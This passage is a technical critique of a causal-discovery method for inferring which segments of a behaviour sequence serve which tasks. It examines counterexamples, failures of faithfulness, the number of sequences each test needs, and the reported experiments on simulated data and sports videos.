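The theorem would fail for single-step segments in two ways. For neighbouring segments, the band set would contain the states being compared, because the state just before s_{k+1} is s_k. For segments further apart, the test could mark the wrong step, because an action affects the next state, which then carries information about the previous step's task as well as its own. Suppose a task uses steps k−1 and v but not step k. If steps k−1 and k are connected, the path s_k ← a_{k−1} → g_i ← a_v ← s_v is open, and the test wrongly marks step k. Comparing the last states of longer segments avoids this error because the previous action is then in the same segment.

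Zheng and colleagues also claim, in their Corollary 1, that if segments have more than two steps, any state can represent its segment, not just the last. The observer can pick any s_j from one segment and any s_q from the other, and condition on the task and the states on either side of each. They conclude that the result is robust to how the sequence is divided.

The corollary fails at the first step of a segment, where the preceding action belongs to the segment before. Take nine steps in three segments of three, and a task that uses segments 1 and 3 only. To ask whether segments 2 and 3 share it, let s_4 represent segment 2 and s_8 represent segment 3. The conditioning set is then s_3, s_5, s_7, s_9 and g. If steps 3 and 4 are connected, the following path is open:

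s_4 ← a_3 → g ← a_8 ← s_8

The path's only collider is g, which is known, and neither action is in the conditioning set, so s_4 and s_8 are dependent under faithfulness. The corollary then implies that segment 2 serves the task, although none of the segment's actions feed into the task.

For a numerical example, let all the states be independent standard normal variables except s_4, which equals s_3 + a_3 plus noise of variance 1. Each action is again its state plus noise of variance 1, and g is the sum of the six actions in segments 1 and 3, plus noise of variance 1. The partial correlation of s_4 and s_8 is −1/√171, or about −0.076. If s_5 or s_6 represents segment 2 instead, the partial correlation is 0, but the corollary requires all three choices to agree.

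The proof has a gap. It correctly shows that an action next to s_j must feed into the task, then concludes that the whole segment is relevant because the steps of a segment share their tasks. This conclusion follows only if the action is in the same segment as s_j.

The fix is to exclude the first step of every segment after the first. This also prevents a second failure, in which s_j is the last state of one segment and s_q is the first state of the next, so each appears in the conditioning set for the other. Theorem 1 is unaffected because it always uses last states, but the claim of robustness needs the same exception.

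### From pairs of segments to the whole table

Zheng and colleagues' Algorithm 1 builds the table from these comparisons, starting with an empty one. For each task, it tests every pair of segments and marks both as serving that task if the two states are dependent. At the end, it gives each time step the marks of its segment.

If every test gives the right answer, the finished table is correct. A segment that serves a task shares it with at least one other segment, so the algorithm marks the segment when it tests that pair. This relies on the assumption that each task appears in at least two segments, because a task confined to one would leave an empty column. A segment that doesn't serve the task is never dependent on another in the test for that task, so it stays unmarked. Tasks can interleave, since each test involves only one pair of segments and one task. Each column belongs to a particular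 recorded score, so the columns can't swap places as they could if the tasks were unnamed.

N segments form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so M tasks require M·N(N−1)/2 tests. Twenty time steps split into two-step segments give 45 pairs, so four tasks require 180 tests. Forty time steps require 760 tests for the same four tasks. The running time of the algorithm as Zheng and colleagues state it grows with the square of the number of segments, although they write that it grows linearly.

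Because the task is measured, though, the number of tests can be linear. The observer can compare a segment with the task directly, by checking whether s_{kL} and g_i are dependent given only s_{kL−1} and s_{kL+1}. As in the proof above, conditioning on these two neighbours closes every path through the flow of events, and other tasks are closed colliders. Any open path from s_{kL} to g_i must therefore pass through a_{kL} or a_{kL−1}, both of which lie in segment k. This takes one test per segment and task, or 40 instead of 180 in the example with twenty steps.

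The direct test can also find a task that appears in only one segment. In the four-state example, it gives a partial correlation of 1/√7 (about 0.38). This is more than twice the size of the −1/6 from the pairwise test, so it is easier to detect in a limited sample.

The pairwise test is still useful when the task never varies. If every picnic in a collection succeeded with the same score, we can't relate the steps to the score. But the steps that produced the success may still be dependent on each other within the collection. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) gives a condition under which such filtering is identifiable from the observed sequences alone.

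### What "unsupervised" means here

Both versions of the test use the value of g_i, so the observer needs a value for every task in every recording. Zheng and colleagues explain that their condition is testable because the task variables "are observed". Yet in their abstract they describe the task structure as identifiable "in a fully unsupervised manner", a phrase that also appears in an earlier version by Zheng, Feng and colleagues, *Provably Learning Task-Relevant World Representation*. In a summary for general readers, Zheng and colleagues write that AI systems can discover the hidden structure of tasks "even without human supervision".

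The theorem does not recover tasks from behaviour alone, though a reader could easily take the wording to mean that it does. Without the diary, the observer in the picnic example could not run the test. The wording is defensible if it means that nobody has to label which steps serve which task.

Much of the result also depends on measuring the tasks. Tasks are effects of actions by definition, so they can come last in the time order. If the actions were recorded too, Pearl's theorem about variables in a known order would already determine every arrow into the tasks, as long as its other conditions held. Theorem 1 adds a way to fill in the table without recorded actions, using a few known variables at a time.

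Zheng and colleagues offer two approaches for when the tasks are unmeasured. One is to infer a representation of each task from data and use it in place of g_i. They say this representation should be learned independently of the conditional independences being tested.

Whether this works depends on how the representation relates to the task. A noisy copy is good enough in principle, because it is a descendant of the task, and conditioning on it opens the same paths. In the four-state example, replacing g with a copy that has extra noise of variance 4 weakens the nonzero partial correlation from −1/6 to −1/10, while the partial correlation that was zero stays zero.

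A representation that blends two tasks is more dangerous. Suppose the first segment serves only the picnic and the second only the parcel, and each task's score is the sum of its two actions plus noise of variance 1. If the inferred representation is the sum of the two scores, something like "a successful afternoon", the partial correlation of s_2 and s_4 is −1/7. That is almost as strong as when the segments share a task, so the algorithm would wrongly merge the two tasks.

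The worst case is a representation that a model computes from the recording. It is then an effect of every state that goes into it, so conditioning on it can make those states dependent regardless of the real tasks. If the representation were s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4, then knowing it along with s_1 and s_3 would reveal the sum of s_2 and s_4, and their partial correlation would be −1. Learning the representation independently of the tests doesn't prevent this, because the dependence comes from the representation's inputs, not its training. A safe substitute gets its information about the behaviour only through the task's outcome, as a photograph of the finished picnic might.

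Zheng and colleagues' other answer is to start with a large pool of candidate tasks, from which they say the algorithm provably picks out the correct subset, along with the steps that serve each member. The observer then doesn't need to know in advance which tasks are real, but still needs a value for every candidate in every recording. The guarantee holds only if the superfluous candidates are unrelated to the real tasks. An unrelated candidate, such as a neighbour's lottery result, gets an empty column, but one that depends on a real task gets marks. "Someone photographed the picnic" would get the same marks as the picnic, and "a successful afternoon" would get those of the picnic and the parcel together.

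Software can already produce plausible pools. The system in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) infers lists of tasks from recordings of people and AI agents using computers. On successful agent runs from the SkillsBench benchmark, the inferred tasks matched the assigned one 93% of the time, although the system never saw the assignment. Its estimate of the number of simultaneous tasks was off by less than one on average, even as the true number rose from 2 to 15.

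An observer could use such a list to decide which outcomes to look for. The outcomes themselves have to come from another source, because scores computed from the same traces would be effects of the states under test. For example, if one of the inferred tasks was to send an invoice, the observer would do better to ask the customer whether it arrived.

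## When the independence pattern misleads

According to Zheng and colleagues' theorem, two segments share a task exactly when their last states are dependent given the task and the neighbouring states. This equivalence can fail if the arrows run differently from the assumed graph, if some recordings are missing, or if the data are unfaithful to the graph. The tests still produce a table in these cases, and nothing in the table shows that it is wrong. The failures below follow from d-separation and short calculations, except where a source is named.

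Several of them reuse the earlier four-state example, in which s_2 and s_4 had a partial correlation of −1/6 given s_1, s_3 and the task.

### A goal that drives the actions

Suppose the observer replaces the evening score with the morning diary entry, which records an intention. The arrows now run from g to the actions, so conditioning on g closes the paths through it instead of opening them. The neighbouring states close the other paths, as before, so the last states of any two segments are independent. The algorithm therefore returns an empty column for the goal, even though that goal directed the whole afternoon. Zheng and colleagues consider such independence unrealistic, but it will hold for an agent that chooses its actions from a goal, once the neighbouring states are known.

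The direct test from the previous section, which compares one segment's last state with the task g, works better here. If the steps are connected, the task influences the action that leads to that state, so the state and the task are generally dependent. An observer might find that several segments each depend on g, but that no two of them depend on each other given g. Under faithfulness, this can't happen if the task is an effect of the actions, so it is evidence that the task is a cause.

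### By-products that pass for tasks

A delivery robot's battery runs down a little with every movement. Battery drain is therefore a common effect of the robot's actions, which is all that the theorem requires of a task, so it is marked as a task in every segment where the robot moved. In the four-state example, renaming g from "picnic score" to "battery drain" would leave the partial correlation at −1/6.

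The theorem thus identifies common effects of actions, whether or not anyone intended them. This matters most when the observer starts from a pool of candidate tasks. If the pool contains parcels delivered, battery drain and tyre wear, all three will pass the independence test.

An aim and a by-product can have identical places in the graph, so more recordings of the same kind won't distinguish them, but an experiment might. If the robot takes a different route after being told that the delivery address has changed, its behaviour depends on where the parcel ends up. If the robot gets an unlimited power supply and moves exactly as before, saving power probably wasn't one of its aims.

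### Recordings of successes only

The theorem applies only if every task except the one being tested stays unknown, but keeping only the successful runs conditions on all of them at once.

Suppose both segments of the four-state example serve the parcel errand, and the observer sees only afternoons when the errand reached a particular score. The observer tests an irrelevant candidate, the neighbour's lottery result. Conditioning on the lottery changes nothing, but the filter has already made the segments dependent through the parcel errand. The partial correlation of s_2 and s_4 is −1/6, so the lottery gets the same test result as the parcel errand. Real filters usually set a minimum score instead of an exact one, which weakens the effect. If the observer keeps the afternoons with above-average parcel scores, the correlation is about −0.10 when s_1 and s_3 are at their average values.

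Filtering can even link segments that have no task in common. If the drive across town serves both the picnic and the parcel, this path is open in a collection where both succeeded:

s_shop → a_shop → picnic ← a_drive → parcel ← a_queue ← s_queue

Shopping and queuing at the post office are then dependent, and the algorithm marks both for whatever candidate the observer happens to be testing.

Biologists have the same problem with cell cultures. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes cultures in which fast-growing cells take over before anyone takes measurements. Two genes that both affect growth then become associated among the surviving cells, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that one influences the other.

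### Goals that depend on parity

Electricians can wire a lamp to several switches so that flipping any one of them reverses it. Suppose a lamp has six such switches and someone sets one at each of six time steps. The states are six independent fair coins, each action copies its state, and g records whether the lamp is on. The lamp is on if an odd number of switches are up, so g is the parity of the six states. With two-step segments, the theorem calls for three tests:

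| Segments | States compared | Known | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | s_2, s_4 | s_1, s_3, s_5, g | s_6 |
| {1, 2} and {5, 6} | s_2, s_6 | s_1, s_3, s_5, g | s_4 |
| {3, 4} and {5, 6} | s_4, s_6 | s_3, s_5, g | s_1, s_2 |

In each row at least one fair coin is unknown. That coin makes the lamp's parity equally likely to be odd or even whatever values the two compared states take, so knowing g gives no information about them. All three tests return independence and the lamp's column is empty, although every switch matters. The arrows are as the theorem assumes, and only faithfulness fails.

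The smallest failure of this kind is a well-known example with two fair coins and a third variable that records, with some noise, whether they differ. Any two of the three variables are independent, although the coins cause the third. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) use this example in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*. They propose 2-adjacency faithfulness, which allows a variable to be independent of each of two causes separately if it depends on the pair. The lamp example violates even this assumption, because any six of its seven variables are mutually independent.

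Exact parity with fair coins is a special case, but a small departure from it may not make the dependence detectable. If the sixth switch is up 60% of the time, s_2 and s_4 have a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 in the first test, depending on the values of the known variables. These cancel out, so a test based on partial correlation would still miss the dependence. Marx and colleagues mention currency data with strong three-way interactions, but say that nobody knows how often real data contain interactions that appear only with more than three variables.

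### Agents and worlds without chance

If a program always does the same thing in the same state and runs in a simulator with no randomness, every test returns independence, even when the runs start from very different states and end in very different outcomes. The test conditions on s_{kL−1}, the state before the one it compares. If the two steps are connected, that state fixes the program's action and hence s_{kL}, so s_{kL} can't vary with anything else.

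Some randomness before s_{kL} may not be enough either, because the test also conditions on the state that follows. If a one-to-one rule determines that state from s_{kL}, the observer can work backwards to s_{kL}, so s_{kL} is again fixed. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, describe the general pattern, in which conditioning on an exact copy of a variable closes paths that look open in the graph.

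Few agents outside simulators are fully deterministic, but a very predictable agent causes nearly the same problem. If the states in the four-state example have variance v instead of 1, the partial correlation is −v/(v + 5). For v = 0.01, this is about −0.002, which would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

### Causes that nobody recorded

The supermarket and the post office may both be quiet on a sunny day. If the weather isn't in the log, it connects the two segments by a path that conditioning on the neighbouring states doesn't block. Suppose the weather gives s_2 and s_4 a correlation of 0.5, and the task depends only on the first segment's actions. The partial correlation is then 1/√5, or about 0.45, where the theorem requires 0. The observer marks both segments for this task, and also for the neighbour's lottery result.

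The test can also miss a task that both segments serve. If the weather gives their states a correlation of about 0.19, this cancels the −1/6 and the test detects no dependence.

Zheng and colleagues exclude such influences by assuming that all the noise terms are independent. This assumption rules out not only the weather but also a lasting intention. Someone who sets out to have a picnic keeps that intention all afternoon, and it influences what they do at the shop, on the road and in the park. If the diary records only the evening score, the intention is an unmeasured common cause of states in distant segments, so those segments tend to be dependent whichever score the observer conditions on. The marks may be right for the picnic, but the parcel and the lottery can receive the same marks.

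### Repeating the test without the task

An observer can detect some of these failures by repeating each test without conditioning on g. In the assumed graph, conditioning on the neighbouring states alone makes the last states of any two segments independent, because every task is then a closed collider. If the two states are dependent in the repeated test, something other than a shared effect must connect them.

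| What connects the segments | Without g | With g |
|---|---|---|
| A shared effect, whether task or by-product | independent | dependent |
| A goal that causes actions in both, with connected steps | dependent | independent |
| A filter on success, or an unrecorded common cause | dependent | dependent |
| A parity task, or states without chance variation | independent | independent |
| Nothing | independent | independent |

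These outcomes are usual but not guaranteed, because influences can cancel. The comparison requires one extra test per pair of segments and would expose the spurious marks for the lottery. It can't distinguish an aim from a by-product, or a parity task from no task.

### How often faithfulness fails

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact violations are coincidences. Suppose X influences Z directly with strength c, and also through Y, with strength a from X to Y and b from Y to Z. In a linear model, X and Z are uncorrelated only if c = −ab. The values that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has no volume, so a random draw of a, b and c almost never lands on it. Spirtes and colleagues proved in 1993 that unfaithful parameter values have measure zero for linear Gaussian models, and *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (Meek, 1995) proves the same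 for discrete models.

Boeken and colleagues extend the defence to the nonparametric setting that the theorem requires. Volume has no natural counterpart there, so they instead measure how close two distributions are by the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. By this measure, there are faithful distributions arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one, and all distributions close enough to a faithful one are also faithful. They point out that a set can be exceptional in this sense without being improbable. Some sets of numbers, for example, contain no interval but still take up half the length of the interval they lie in.

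In a finite sample, a dependence that is close to zero looks the same as one that is exactly zero. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), therefore use a stronger condition called λ-strong-faithfulness. For Gaussian data, it requires every partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero to exceed a threshold λ in absolute value. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012), measured how often linear models fail this condition. They generated random graphs with ten variables and about two links per variable, and drew the strength of each link uniformly between −1 and 1. Nearly all the models failed for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001.

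The share of models that fail grows with the size of the graph. For trees, in which only one path joins any two variables, Uhler and colleagues prove that at least 1 − (1 − λ)^{p−1} of the models with p variables fail. With 101 variables and λ = 0.01, that is at least 63%. Weak links explain much of this, and the share falls considerably for trees when every link has to be strong. When many paths join the same two variables, strong links hardly help, because the effects along those paths can still nearly cancel. The graph behind the segment theorem has many such paths, with up to nine open between two compared states.

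These percentages overstate the risk to a task table, because a model fails if any of its many partial correlations is too small, while the segment theorem uses only a few of them. The failure rate fell slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only the correlations between linked variables, with limited conditioning sets.

A more serious difficulty is that the coincidence argument treats every link as a separate random draw, whereas an agent often applies the same rule at every step. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor without checking where it is. Each move a_t has variance 1, the wheels slip at each step by a random amount with variance 1, and g is the sum of four moves plus noise. The move a_1 carries the robot to s_2 and contributes to g, so the graph has open paths between s_2 and s_4 given s_1, s_3 and g. But their partial correlation is exactly 0, because a_1 and a_2 are equally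 reliable. The best estimate of a_1 + a_2 is therefore half the distance from s_1 to s_3, and knowing s_2 doesn't improve it.

This cancellation holds for any amount of randomness, as long as the amount is the same at every step. For restricted families of models, Boeken and colleagues assume that at least one member is faithful, but this family has none. Adding a little feedback makes the robot's model faithful, but the task is hardly easier to recover. If the robot corrects a tenth of its displacement with each move, the partial correlation is 0.008.

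### Agents that hold things steady

Some agents act in order to produce cancellation. According to the philosopher of science Weinberger, Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover object that exact cancellation is likely when a policymaker is trying to bring it about. Andersen (2013) argues similarly in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that the mechanisms evolved organisms use to maintain an equilibrium are highly likely to violate faithfulness.

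*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulates a simple controller of this type, which adjusts its output to keep a quantity at a set value despite an outside disturbance. The output directly affects the controlled quantity, but their correlation was 0.002. The disturbance also affects the quantity directly, with a correlation of 0.043, which Kennaway counts as indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance are connected only through the controlled quantity, yet their correlation was −0.999. A controller that holds the quantity close to its set value produces this pattern without finely chosen settings.

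A car's cruise control illustrates this problem for the segment theorem. Suppose one candidate task is the average speed of each trip, and the cruise control keeps it the same however hilly the road is. Conditioning on a constant changes nothing, so speed gets an empty column. Fuel consumption varies from trip to trip and depends on every use of the throttle, so its column is filled with marks. The table would therefore list fuel consumption, which is only a by-product, and omit the speed that the cruise control is meant to maintain.

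Deleting every trip except those with a particular average speed makes the throttle settings dependent on one another, but this dependence doesn't arise when all the trips have the same average speed because the controller works well. A competent agent may therefore leave less evidence of its aim than an incompetent one whose failures someone deleted.

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that the usual defences of faithfulness fail for systems like these and expects such systems to be widespread. But he argues that they don't undermine causal inference, because models at different time scales can each represent the dependences correctly. A recording that captures the car slowing down before the throttle responds contains information that hourly averages lack. But the recording has to be fast enough. Kennaway also considers a capacitor,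 in which changes in voltage determine the current, and finds that widely spaced samples of a randomly varying voltage show no sign of the connection.

### Weaker assumptions

Many methods need less than full faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference*, split it into weaker conditions and show that data can reveal violations of some of them. They also found that procedures adapted to a weaker condition were more robust when full faithfulness held. One of the weaker conditions is adjacency faithfulness, which requires variables linked by an arrow to be dependent regardless of which other variables are conditioned on. Another, minimality, requires only that removing any arrow from the graph would break the Markov condition. Frugality means preferring the graph with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition.

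Weakening the faithfulness assumption has drawbacks. Zhang and Spirtes (2016), in *The three faces of faithfulness*, explain that full faithfulness justifies algorithms that are faster and need smaller samples to reach the right answer. Under another weak version, k-triangle-faithfulness, the method sometimes has to return "undecidable".

Observers of behaviour have an advantage over most users of these methods because they know the time order. Uhler and colleagues note that when the order of the variables is known, it is enough to test each possible arrow separately, and the problems with faithfulness don't arise. If the task is an effect of the actions, an observer can record the actions and test whether a_t and g are dependent given all the other actions. This test detects the dependence for the lamp, because each switch determines the lamp's state once the other five are known. It also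 detects the dependence for the robot in the corridor, where the partial correlation between any move and the task is 0.71 instead of 0.

The conditioning set then grows with the length of the recording, unlike the one in the segment theorem. The test is also still useless for a deterministic agent if a_t can be inferred from its other actions.

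## How much data the tests need, and how well they have worked

In a finite log, chance almost always gives even unrelated steps a small partial correlation, so the observer has to judge whether a value is too large for chance to explain. In the easiest case, where the data are linear and Gaussian, a short calculation shows how many sequences this takes.

### Testing a partial correlation

The standard test for Gaussian data comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. In the four-step example, the observer calculates r, the partial correlation of s_2 and s_4 in the sample, given s_1, s_3 and g. Fisher's formula converts it into a score,

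z = √(n − c − 3) × ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

where n is the number of sequences and c is the number of known variables, here three. If s_2 and s_4 are independent given the known variables, z has roughly a standard normal distribution, so it lies beyond ±1.96 in only 5% of samples. An observer who infers dependence whenever z is beyond ±1.96 is testing at the 5% level.

When the two segments share the task, the true partial correlation is −1/6. With 100 sequences, the typical score is √94 × (−0.168), or about −1.6, which is too close to zero to count as a detection. Because samples vary, the test would still detect the shared task a little over a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 280 sequences. With 10,000 sequences, the typical score is −16.8 and the test almost never misses the shared task.

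### Why long tasks need more data

Now let the task be the sum of T actions instead of four, plus noise, with everything else as before. Its variance is 2T + 1, because each action contributes 2 and the noise contributes 1. Knowing the four neighbouring states removes 4 of this, so the task's correlation with each of the two compared states is 1/√(2T − 3). Bringing in the task gives a partial correlation of

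−(1/(2T − 3)) / (1 − 1/(2T − 3)) = −1/(2T − 4).

The denominator goes up by one if the two segments are next to each other, and by one if the later segment ends the sequence, because there are then fewer neighbouring states. Both apply in the four-step example, so its denominator is 6.

The pairwise test looks for a trade-off between two steps once their total is known. In a long task, many other steps could make up the difference, so the trade-off is weak. The partial correlation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, and halving it quadruples the number of sequences needed, so that number grows with the square of T. For the direct test, which compares a single state with the task, the partial correlation is 1/√(2T − 1), so the number of sequences needed grows only in proportion to T.

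The table shows the number of sequences at which the average score reaches the 5% threshold. With that many sequences, a test detects the dependence only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many.

| Steps in the task | Partial correlation, pairwise test | Sequences, pairwise test | Sequences, direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.083 | 560 | 60 |
| 20 | −0.028 | 5,000 | 150 |
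| 40 | −0.013 | 22,000 | 310 |
| 100 | −0.005 | 148,000 | 770 |

These figures assume that every step matters equally. Two steps that dominate the outcome are easier to link, and minor steps are harder.

### One timetable for all the sequences

Each sequence supplies only one value each of s_4, s_8 and g. The 5,000 sequences must therefore share a timetable, meaning that each step serves the same tasks in every sequence. A single recording of 5,000 consecutive afternoons works only if the observer can cut it into afternoons that all follow the same plan.

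Mixing timetables can create links that exist in none of the sequences. Suppose the person runs an errand in the first segment on half of the days and in the second segment on the other half. In the four-step example, g is a_1 + a_2 plus noise on half of the days and a_3 + a_4 plus noise on the rest. Over all the days, the partial correlation of s_2 and s_4 is −1/17, so with enough data the algorithm marks both segments, although the person never runs the errand in both on the same day. Sorting the days by timetable first would prevent this, but the observer does not know the timetables and is trying to find them.

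Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of a finite-sample analysis is a limitation when data are sparse, and note that frontier models often train on web-scale data. But web-scale data helps little here, because the web contains few collections of thousands of sequences with the same timetable.

### False marks

When twenty steps are split into two-step segments, Algorithm 1 compares each segment with the other nine for each task, and marks the segment if any test finds dependence. If the segment has nothing to do with the task, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Assuming the tests err independently, the chance of a false mark is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. With forty steps, it is 62%. More sequences don't reduce these figures, because the observer fixes the 5% level.

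Missed detections do less damage than false ones, because a segment that shares a task with several others has several chances to be marked, whereas the algorithm never removes a mark.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Four tasks require 180 tests at this length, and dividing the 5% threshold by 180 keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole table below 5%. The score then has to be beyond about ±3.6, which on average takes about 17,000 sequences for a task with twenty steps. The direct test requires only 40 tests, so about 400 sequences are enough. Longer segments also reduce false marks. Cutting the twenty steps into four segments of five leaves three comparisons for each segment and a 14% chance of a false mark at the original threshold, but the table can no longer show a task that starts or stops within a segment.

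### No test is valid for every distribution

Fisher's test has the right false-alarm rate because the data are linear and Gaussian. The segment theorem assumes neither, and Zheng and colleagues write that their procedure "requires no parametric assumptions". That is true when the exact distribution is known, but no test on a finite sample is equally general.

The reason is a theorem proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018). If a test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. A test that ignored the data and reported dependence at random 5% of the time would do as well.

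The proof hides one variable inside another. If X is 0.37 and Z is 0.52, for example, Z becomes 0.5200000037. The change is too small to affect the test's result, but anyone who knows the new Z exactly can read X from its last digits. Y then adds no information about X, so X and Y are independent given the new Z. (The actual construction uses binary digits and adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous.) For any sample size, every distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z has a near-copy in which they are independent given Z. A test that often detects the dependence in the original will therefore give false alarms about as often on the copy.

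Ordinary independence, with nothing held fixed, is easier to test. The observer can shuffle the values of Y among the afternoons, which destroys any connection with X, and see whether the original correlation is unusually strong compared with the shuffled ones. To hold Z fixed, the observer would have to shuffle Y only among afternoons with the same value of Z, and when Z is continuous, no two afternoons have exactly the same value.

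It is implausible that the tenth decimal place of a car's position records what the driver bought, but a fully nonparametric analysis doesn't rule it out, so the observer has to. Less contrived distributions also cause problems. In another example from Shah and Peters, X and Y are each Z multiplied by separate noise, and Z and both noise terms are standard normal. Traffic might have this kind of effect if it made the times for two legs of a trip more variable without making either leg longer on average. X and Y are independent given Z, but the usual tests of partial correlation have the wrong false-alarm rate. Fisher's test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of about 26% in large samples, because the product of X and Y has variance 3 where the test assumes 1.

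The impossibility result applies only if the known variables are continuous. When they take a few values, as in a log of coded events, the observer can test for ordinary independence separately within each combination of their values. But the band set has up to five variables. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, while five variables with ten values each have 100,000, and most of those 100,000 would contain too few sequences to test.

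### What smoothness restores

To get a usable test, the observer has to restrict the distributions in which X and Y are independent given Z. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) sets out several ways to do this. One, a Lipschitz condition, limits how quickly the distribution of X can change with Z:

‖p(X | Z = z) − p(X | Z = z′)‖₁ ≤ L |z − z′|.

The left side is the total difference between the two distributions, and L is a constant. This condition excludes the hidden digits, because changing the tenth decimal place of Z would alter X completely.

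Shah and Peters propose a test based on prediction instead. The observer predicts X from Z and Y from Z using any regression method, multiplies the two errors for each sequence, and checks whether the products average zero. In large samples, the false-alarm rate is correct if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of sequences, and some milder conditions hold. With 10,000 sequences, each mean squared error should be well below 0.01. The test can detect only dependences that make the average product nonzero, so it would miss the lamp with six switches even when one switch is slightly biased.

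The required smoothness of the relationships depends on the number of known measurements, d. According to Shah and Peters, at least one of the two regression functions must have a smoothness β, roughly its number of derivatives, that satisfies β/(2β + d) ≥ 1/4, or equivalently β ≥ d/2. For a band set of four single-number states and one task score, that function needs about two and a half derivatives. If each state consists of ten numbers, it needs more than twenty, unless it has some simpler form, such as a linear dependence on only a few of the measurements.

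Even with a valid test, no sample size is always sufficient. A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution, its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size keeps the chance of error small for every distribution that the assumptions allow. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that no procedure for finding the equivalence class of a causal graph is uniformly consistent under the Markov condition and faithfulness.

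Their setting includes graphs with an unknown time order or hidden common causes. The task table has the same problem even without these, because for any sample size, some faithful model has a partial correlation too small to detect. The corridor robot that corrects a tenth of its displacement has a partial correlation of 0.008, so the average score reaches the 5% threshold only after about 60,000 sequences. For the very predictable agent, whose partial correlation is −0.002, it takes nearly a million.

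A uniform guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how weak a real dependence can be. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, assume that certain correlations are not much weaker than the causal links behind them. Another assumption, λ-strong-faithfulness, sets a minimum strength for real dependences. If that minimum is 0.01, about 38,000 sequences are enough to bring the average score to the threshold.

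### Simulated sequences

Zheng and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on data that satisfy all of its assumptions. They drew random task tables, generated 10,000 sequences per dataset from linear Gaussian models, and removed a fifth of the connections between consecutive segments, each two steps long. In one set of runs, they increased the sequence length from 8 to 20 steps, with about one task for every five steps. In another, they kept the length at 20 and increased the number of tasks from 2 to 10. They used Fisher's test at the 5% level and repeated each setting ten times.

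They compared the algorithm with canonical correlation analysis, group lasso and the template factorisation by Qiu and colleagues. Canonical correlation analysis finds the combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. Group lasso is a form of regression that drops whole groups of predictors if they contribute little. They measured accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect table and 0 for one no better than chance.

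Algorithm 1 performed best on both measures at every sequence length and number of tasks, although its performance fell as the sequences grew longer and the tasks more numerous. At 20 steps it took 0.02 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the factorisation and 82 seconds for group lasso.

False marks would explain at least part of the drop in accuracy as sequences get longer. At the 5% level, the chance of marking an irrelevant segment rises from 14% at 8 steps to 37% at 20. If half the segments serve each task and the tests find all of those, false marks alone would cut accuracy from about 93% to 82% over the same range. The drop as tasks are added is harder to explain, because the other tasks are closed colliders and adding more of them shouldn't make any single mark harder to get right. It may come from how the random tables were drawn or how the marks were scored.

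The comparison favours Algorithm 1 in one respect, because the factorisation looks for patterns that recur over time and a randomly drawn table may not contain any. A comparison with the direct test would be more informative, since that test uses the same measured tasks and should need far fewer sequences.

### Sports videos

For a test on real recordings, Zheng and colleagues used the dataset from *SportsHHI* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 80 basketball and 80 volleyball videos, each about 24 seconds long. Professional athletes and experienced amateurs labelled the interactions between pairs of players in five frames of each second of video, using 34 categories such as "pass-catch" in basketball and "co-block" in volleyball. In the experiment, these categories are the tasks, and the aim is to find which apply to each frame.

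The experiment is closer to recognising activities than to discovering goals. The label "pass-catch" names what two players are doing at that moment, whereas a task in the theorem is an outcome to which actions in at least two segments contribute.

The tasks also have no measured outcome. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, represents each task and each image as a list of numbers called an embedding. If a task's embedding is computed from its name, it is the same in every frame, so conditioning on it changes nothing. If it is computed from the frames, it is an effect of the states, and conditioning on it can create false links.

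A neural network estimates the hidden states from the image embeddings, with one state variable per person in the frame. Wu and colleagues count more than ten people in an average frame, so the band set includes about forty state variables. Zheng and colleagues consider a direct test infeasible at this size, so they estimate the conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are conditionally independent.

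The estimate uses two networks. One compresses the band set into a short summary. The other learns to distinguish real pairs of states from mismatched pairs, in which the second state comes from a case with the same or a similar summary. If it does this better than it could after shuffling, the algorithm infers dependence. If the summary loses information about the neighbouring states, ordinary continuity between moments would look like a shared task. Mixing cases with similar summaries also relies on smoothness, because it treats nearby values as interchangeable.

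The videos aren't aligned in time either, so the tenth second of one match doesn't correspond to the tenth second of another. The network gets enough examples by training on all pairs of segments and all tasks at once. This is a reasonable way to learn from limited video, but the segment theorem covers only one pair and one task at a time, so its guarantee doesn't extend to pooled training.

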